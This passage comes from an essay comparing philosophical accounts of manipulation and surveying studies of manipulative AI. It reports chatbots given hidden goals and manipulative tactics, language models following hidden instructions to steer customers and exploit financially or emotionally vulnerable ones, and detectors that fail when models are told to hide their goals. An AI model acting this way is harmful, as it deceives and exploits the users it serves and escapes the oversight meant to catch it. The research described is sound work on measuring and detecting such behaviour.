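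For Cohen, it matters somewhat whether a bias is rational, because if it is, one of the ten criteria for manipulation may not be met. But the rug seller still meets several others, such as acting for his own benefit and exploiting a vulnerability. In his favor, he doesn't meet the criterion of a low baseline expectation of influence, since people who visit a market expect sellers to try to influence them.

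The Journal of Practical Ethics published a debate between Noggle and Cohen in 2026 and plans to publish four commentaries on it in March 2027.

### Whether every salesman is a manipulator

Most salespeople talk to customers to sell things. If a motive like that is enough for manipulation, a seller who turns over a rug to show its knots may be a manipulator, even though the knots are good evidence. A restaurant that puts its most profitable dish at the top of the menu may be one too, even though denying C usually excused it.

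Klenk replies that a persuader need not care about his audience's ultimate goals. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine is not manipulating its readers, even if she does not care what happens to them. This seems right, but Klenk's own test may not support it. If she would have put up a misleading poster had it sold more, she is like the politician with the good environmental arguments, whom Klenk counts as a manipulator. She avoids that verdict only if she is committed to informing people, which many marketers are not.

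Noggle's account does better here. In 2018 he suggested asking whether the persuader is trying to improve or degrade the target's "decision-making situation". A true poster improves it, and so does showing someone the knots, whatever the motive, but the $3,000 anchor degrades it. The verdict on the restaurant would then depend on whether the owner was trying to steer customers away from dishes they would like more. Noggle admits that it is unclear whether dressing well for an interview or staging a house for sale is manipulation, as these create good impressions without giving reasons.

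Cohen argues that Gorin's definition is too broad. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder does not track reasons, but it is hardly manipulation. And if people always have some selfish motive, as many thinkers have believed, then condition 2 or 3 could apply to almost any good advice. In Cohen's example, David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, hoping that she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen thinks David would be manipulating Dina if he had sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked for his opinion. His advice and ulterior motive are the same in both, so Gorin's definition can't distinguish the two cases.

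One could also accept that manipulation is everywhere. Cohen's list of everyday manipulations includes advertising, greeting a grouchy landlord cheerfully, and setting your own alarm clock ten minutes fast. He argues that manipulation is not inherently bad, and Klenk agrees that it is sometimes harmless, for example between lovers. This view is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful as a warning. If the cheerful tenant is a manipulator too, we learn little about whether anyone should stop the rug seller by calling the seller one.

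### Persuaders without clear intentions

Judging the persuader also makes the verdict depend on facts that the target can't see. Suppose another grocer has the same layout, but only because his delivery door is near the entrance and the high-profit snacks are heavy. His customers take the same snacks and lose as much as the first grocer's customers. On most of these accounts, only the first grocer manipulates anyone. Those who deny C have the reverse problem, because they had to say that the rug seller manipulated only one of two buyers he treated identically. The conclusion about the grocers is easier to accept, because we already distinguish a liar from someone who passes on the same falsehood in good faith.

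The distinction is harder to apply when the persuader is software. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, describes a social media platform that aims to maximize engagement and whose AI quickly learns which videos each user is most likely to click on. Gorin's definition requires a persuader who acts deliberately, and three of its four conditions concern the persuader's beliefs or motives. The trickery account requires an attempt to make someone fall short of a norm. The AI, however, may have no view about what its users have reason to watch.

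We could look for the intention in the people who run the system, if they know what it is doing. But suppose that a third grocer leaves the layout to software, which tries different arrangements, keeps whichever earns the most, and ends up putting the worse snacks by the entrance. This grocer has never heard of satisficing and hasn't noticed where the snacks are. He intended to make money, not to steer anyone towards a worse snack. Yet his customers are in the same position as those of the grocer who planned it.

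Klenk's account works better here because it allows for manipulation that nobody planned. People who sulk or turn on the charm may be so absorbed in getting what they want that they never think about how they are doing it. The software would have kept the layout even if the layout had done nothing to help customers see what they had reason to buy, because it kept whatever earned the most. We can say this without deciding whether software has intentions. Klenk suggests that causal models could help answer counterfactual questions of this kind.

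Manipulation still requires something that selects the method. Parmer discusses evidence that candidates at the top of a ballot often gain some votes from their position. If the order is alphabetical, nobody is manipulating the voters, although nobody chose the order to reveal reasons to them either. An official who put her cousin first would be manipulating them. Software that keeps profitable layouts is more like the official than the alphabet, because it selects layouts for their effect on people. A chatbot is a less clear case if its developers rewarded it both for explaining things well and for pleasing users, since training may have kept its methods partly because they reveal reasons.

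Cohen's approach can also cover software, because it treats no single criterion as necessary, not even intention. But he gives no formula for combining the criteria and leaves the verdict to perception. If one tester sees the third grocer's software as operating the customers and another sees an ordinary shop, his account offers no way to settle the disagreement.

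## How the tests judge the same cases, and what they require for AI systems

Two testers who disagree about a grocer's software may do so because they have different views of what manipulation is. We can find out by comparing their verdicts on simpler cases. In the table below, "yes" means that someone who holds the view would call the case manipulation. The table uses the change test for the unlimited reasoner, the target's loss for the informed policy, and, for the persuader, Klenk's question of whether he chose his method because it would help the target see her reasons.

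| Case | A rational response can't be manipulated | Unlimited reasoner | Informed policy | Informed consent | Persuader's choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rug seller plants a $3,000 anchor | No: more thought wasn't worth the effort | Yes: her estimate ends up $60 too high | Yes: she would have ignored the number | Yes: she would have refused | Yes: he chose it to raise her estimate |
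| An employer enrolls workers in a pension that suits them | No: keeping it is sensible | No: their beliefs are no less accurate | No: they lose nothing | No, if they would approve | Yes: he chose it because people keep defaults |
| A cigarette packet shows a diseased lung | No, if grave risks deserve extra attention | Depends on what the smoker believed | No: she already knows its aim | Yes, if she objects to such pictures | Depends on why officials chose it |
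| A bank spreads its fees over thirty pages when one would do | No: reading them isn't worth the time | Depends on the comparison | Depends on the comparison | Yes: customers would object to the padding | Yes: the bank wanted to deter readers |
| An assistant selling a fund gives only true facts in its favor | No: the customer had reason to trust it | No, for the same reason | Yes: she would have discounted them | Yes, if she expected balanced advice | Yes: it chose the facts that sell |
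| A doctor fairly summarizes twenty trials in a paragraph | No: relying on it saves time | No: it brings her closer to the evidence | No: she would read it the same way | No: she would agree to it | No: he chose it to inform her |

According to all five views, the doctor does not manipulate. Only someone who denies C would say the same of the rug seller, and only if the buyer stopped thinking at a sensible point. The views disagree about the other four cases, and the split varies from case to case.

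The pension default leaves workers no worse off, and most would probably approve of it. It fails only Klenk's test, because the employer would have used it even if it had taught nobody why they should save. It passes Noggle's test because the employer wasn't trying to get anyone to make a mistake.

Under the unlimited-reasoner test, the picture of a lung on a cigarette packet would manipulate some smokers but not others. Suppose the evidence puts a smoker's risk of some disease at 40 percent. If she thought it was 20 percent and the picture raises her estimate to 50, her error falls from 20 points to 10, so the warning passes. If she already had the right figure and the picture raises her estimate by 10 points, it creates an error where there was none, so the warning fails the test and counts as manipulation.

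The verdict on the bank depends on what we compare its thirty-page fee schedule with. Suppose the fees will cost a customer $90 a year, and she would guess $50 if the bank told her nothing. She doesn't read the schedule, so she still guesses $50, whereas an unlimited reasoner would have read it all and known the answer was $90. The schedule adds nothing to her $40 error if the alternative was telling her nothing, but it accounts for the whole error if the alternative was a single page, which she would have read.

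The assistant selling the fund exploits the customer's ignorance of how it picks its facts. Suppose a good fund has four points in its favor and two against, a poor fund has three of each, and she thinks the two kinds are equally common. The assistant mentions three favorable points. If she trusts the assistant to have picked them at random, her confidence that the fund is good should rise from 50 to 80 percent, because all three points would be favorable in 4 of the 20 possible selections for a good fund and in only 1 of 20 for a poor one. But the assistant would have found three favorable points for either kind of fund, so if she had known how it chose, she would have stayed at 50 percent. An unlimited reasoner who shared her trust in the assistant would also reach 80 percent.

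### The cruxes

People who disagree about the rug seller mainly differ on whether an error still counts as an error when it isn't worth the effort of correcting. Experiments that raise the stakes can test whether the buyers' errors were of this kind. If the errors don't shrink, even someone who denies C might have to say that the seller manipulated the buyers. If they do shrink, the question has to be settled by argument. The best argument against the seller is that a good reason to stop thinking doesn't justify the resulting estimate, just as running out of time can justify handing in an exam without making the answers right. To resist this, a defender of the seller would have to show that being rational means only following the best available policy.

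We could also ask people about a case in which the seller treats two buyers identically but only one of them is careless. If most said he manipulated both, an account that denies C would fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" poorly. Klenk notes that research on how people use the concept is at an early stage. He also doesn't think surveys should settle the question, because an AI system might persuade its users that covert influence is legitimate, and that would be no reason to change our theory of manipulation.

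Judging the bank's case requires deciding what to compare its influence with. Researchers can find out how much customers learn from one page and from thirty, and whether the short version leaves out anything important, but this doesn't settle what the bank owed its customers. The right comparison is the one-page version if the bank had a duty to state its fees in a form people could use, or silence if it was free to say nothing. Defaults are harder to judge because they have no equivalent of silence. An employer has to enroll people, leave them out or make them choose, and each option influences how many save.

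To find out whether the persuader's aim matters, we need pairs of cases that differ only in the aim. Gorin's James and the philosophy lecturer who gives the same arguments are one such pair, but their listener dies, so our verdict on James may just reflect moral horror. A better pair would be two shop assistants who recommend the same good kettle in the same words, one because it is good and the other to earn a commission. If we felt that only the second manipulated the customer, that would be stronger evidence that the aim matters. Even someone who defines manipulation by its effects has a reason to care about aims, because aims help predict what a persuader will do next. For example, the assistant who wants the commission is likely to recommend a worse kettle if it pays more.

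The last crux is whether manipulation requires a loss to the target. We could tell people who had gained from an influence how it worked and see whether they objected. If they did, the loss couldn't be the only thing that bothers people about such methods. But this wouldn't prove that the influence was manipulation, because people can also resent honest advice. Anyone who requires a loss has to explain away well-meant tricks, such as the friend's $20 question about an overvalued rug, while anyone who doesn't has to explain what those tricks have in common with swindles. Klenk and Gorin offer such explanations, so the choice partly depends on whether theirs succeed. Either way, lawmakers can reasonably require harm, because they only have to decide which manipulation to punish.

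### Definitions written for AI systems

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed an early definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, a system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for one of three reasons:

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation
- it left her with a faulty mental state
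- it put her under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her if she didn't comply.

A system benefits if the response helps it do better on its objective, for instance by earning more reward in training. Kenton and colleagues included this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from mistakes. They did not require the system to intend anything or the person to lose anything.

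The definition doesn't mention biases, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation. But if a false estimate is a faulty mental state, a chatbot that earned reward for sales and used the rug seller's anchor would meet the definition, whether or not anchoring is resource-rational. They acknowledge that the definition may be too broad, because it can cover graphic warnings about smoking, jokes that briefly mislead and stories with plot twists, but for safety they prefer to know about all such behavior. Klenk objects that a definition with several alternatives makes it hard to know what to fix. For example, a disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but not with influence that bypasses reasoning.

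*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* relies on biases more directly, since it treats exploiting them as one of two routes to manipulation. The paper cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that, under uncertainty, simple heuristics can lead to better decisions than long analysis, but it doesn't use this point to limit its definition. The closest it comes is requiring that the influence be likely to degrade the target's decision-making. This requirement is ambiguous when the bias is rational, because the rug seller leads the buyer to a worse decision without making her way of deciding any worse.

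The 2026 definition by Akbulut and colleagues has a similar gap. Under it, exploiting a bias is one way to circumvent or weaken someone's capacity to reason. If anchoring is part of how a person with limited time reasons, a planted anchor works through her capacity to reason rather than circumventing it. If it isn't, an honest asking price would seem to circumvent that capacity too, because people respond to it in the same way as they do to a planted anchor. *CogManip* sorts manipulation into 15 strategies under three headings. One heading covers tactics that exploit emotional swings and psychological vulnerabilities, with no exception for vulnerabilities that are sensible to have.

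Benthall and Lujan note that recent AI safety proposals have adopted resource rationality, partly because AI systems have to serve people whose ability to think is limited. These definitions of manipulation have not yet adopted it.

### What the Google DeepMind experiments measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, each about public policy, investments or health supplements, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by giving part of their bonus to a campaign group or investing it in a fund. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

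The chatbot always had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

To measure manipulation as a process, the researchers had a language model search the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot had been told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had not.

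To measure outcomes, they compared how often people changed their views or acted on them after talking to the chatbot and after reading the cards. The results varied by subject:

- **Investments:** Both versions of the chatbot changed people's minds, and persuaded them to stake their bonus, more often than the cards did.
- **Public policy:** Both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to sign a petition, and neither was clearly better than the other.
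- **Health:** Only the version told to use manipulative tactics changed more minds than the cards. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held.

Using more of the tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more persuasive. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other groups.

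Of the five views, counting tactics comes closest to judging the persuader, because the count doesn't depend on how well the target reasons. But it covers only the chatbot's text, not its reasons for writing it. It would also miss some of the clearest cases in the table, since a planted anchor, a padded fee schedule and a one-sided choice of facts need not involve any of the eight tactics. Yet a picture of a diseased lung would presumably count as an appeal to fear.

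The outcome measure doesn't match any of the five views. Nobody calculated what participants should have believed, told them about the hidden goal before they decided, or asked them to agree to it. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

The cards were also one-sided by design. In the investment experiments, for example, participants saw three points in favor of one fund and three against its rival. The comparison therefore measures how much further the chatbot moved people than one-sided reading would, so more persuasive cards make the chatbot look less harmful. This may have happened with health, where the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective.

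### What a checker would need

Someone who wanted to apply the five views to a deployed AI system would need different information for each:

- **To decide whether the user responded rationally:** a model of how much effort thinking takes her, and of her usual policy.
- **To compare her with an unlimited reasoner:** her prior, and a model of what the evidence supports.
- **To compare her with her informed policy:** a model of how much effort thinking takes her, the system's method, and an estimate of what she would have done if she had known about it.
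- **To judge by consent:** a record of what the system told her and what she agreed to.
- **To judge the persuader:** evidence of how the system, or whoever trained or instructed it, chose its means.

The comparison with an unlimited reasoner still can't be made for most real conversations. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, have built part of what it requires. They asked people to rate their belief in a claim after every message from a chatbot, and built simulated people to match. They linked each of 27 claims to a few related beliefs in a network of probabilities. A language model splits each message into separate points, and each point raises or lowers some of the probabilities. Another language model scored how human the conversations looked, out of 100. The simulated people got 81, real people got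 80, and an ordinary language model playing the same part got 65.

But this network predicts how people respond, including to rhetoric, not how they should respond. Many of the claims, such as that social media make people stupid, are also disputed. The network could help a checker estimate what someone would have believed without an influence, but not what her evidence supported.

A checker might ask a language model for the posterior instead. But in Cheng and colleagues' simulated trials, the order of the evidence wrongly affected the models' conviction rates. The rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The models still departed from Bayesian updating even when the researchers told them to follow it.

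Measuring the effort of thinking is a little easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) timed how long people spent prompting an AI model, waiting for it and finishing a task, and used a standard questionnaire to ask how demanding the work was. On 15 of the tasks, people reported less effort when they had AI help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that keeps an estimate of a user's cognitive limits and uses it to predict what she will do. A checker could use estimates like these, but a persuader could also use them to predict when the user would stop checking.

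A checker can roughly apply the informed-policy test without measuring effort, by telling some users what the system is doing and comparing them with the rest. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants began to see labels pointing out its tactics and possible motives. On a 100-point scale, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

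The 12-point difference is a reasonable first estimate of how much the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing about it. The estimate may be too low, because the labels appeared only after three replies. It may also be too high, because the labels not only disclosed the chatbot's method but also explained how each tactic might affect the reader and warned her about possible harms. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

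The experiment doesn't show whether people consented. Those who saw the labels trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, yet they went along with it in 40.5 percent of their messages. They had to send at least seven messages to finish the study, so continuing the conversation didn't mean they agreed. A company can easily record what its chatbot disclosed and what a user clicked, but it is much harder to establish that the user understood the disclosure or that the company asked for consent fairly.

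Evidence about the persuader is the most practical to collect, at least for people with access to the system. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the conversations. Two researchers who labeled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs. Smith and colleagues then had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before it wrote each reply, and based the labels on this plan. A developer could log such plans, but an outside checker would rarely see them. A system not built to follow its written plans might also choose its words for some other reason.

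Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, used a similar method on 15 language models. They gave each model everyday decisions with two options, such as whether an airline customer should take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They asked for its recommendation 20 times and kept the decisions on which it was consistent. Then they gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the option it had not recommended.

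Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, never steered customers towards the option in question in more than 2.1 percent of replies. The nine open models did so in 13.9 percent of replies without such an instruction and 54.1 percent with one.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models took advantage of vulnerable customers. Some customers said that money was extremely tight, for example, while otherwise identical ones said that it wasn't an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason, or as pressure, to take the option the company wanted. Expressing sympathy or explaining costs did not count. The researchers then calculated

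(rise in exploitative replies to vulnerable customers) − (rise in exploitative replies to the others)

where each rise is the difference that the hidden instruction made. If exploitative replies rose from 5 to 25 percent for customers who were short of money and from 5 to 15 percent for the others, the result would be 10 points. For the open models, it was actually 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for emotional distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to understand it.

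With this method, we can assess the persuader without deciding whether the customer's response was rational. But it assumes that the model's advice without the instruction is a fair baseline, so it would miss any slant the model already had. It also covers only single replies to invented customers, and it doesn't measure how the replies affect what people do.

An outside checker usually can't repeat the comparison, because she sees the conversation but not the company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained smaller models to judge from the conversation alone. These distinguished exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 83 percent accuracy, while general-purpose language models managed at most 62 percent. Detecting whether the company had set a goal was harder. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the detectors scored above 93 when the company hadn't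 told the assistant to hide the goal. When it had, they scored 61 on the open models and 53 on the commercial ones. Training on a mixture of instructions, including ones to hide the goal, raised the score on the commercial models to 84.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that a checker could look them up. A register would help with goals that companies set deliberately, but not with tendencies, such as flattery, that an assistant developed in training.
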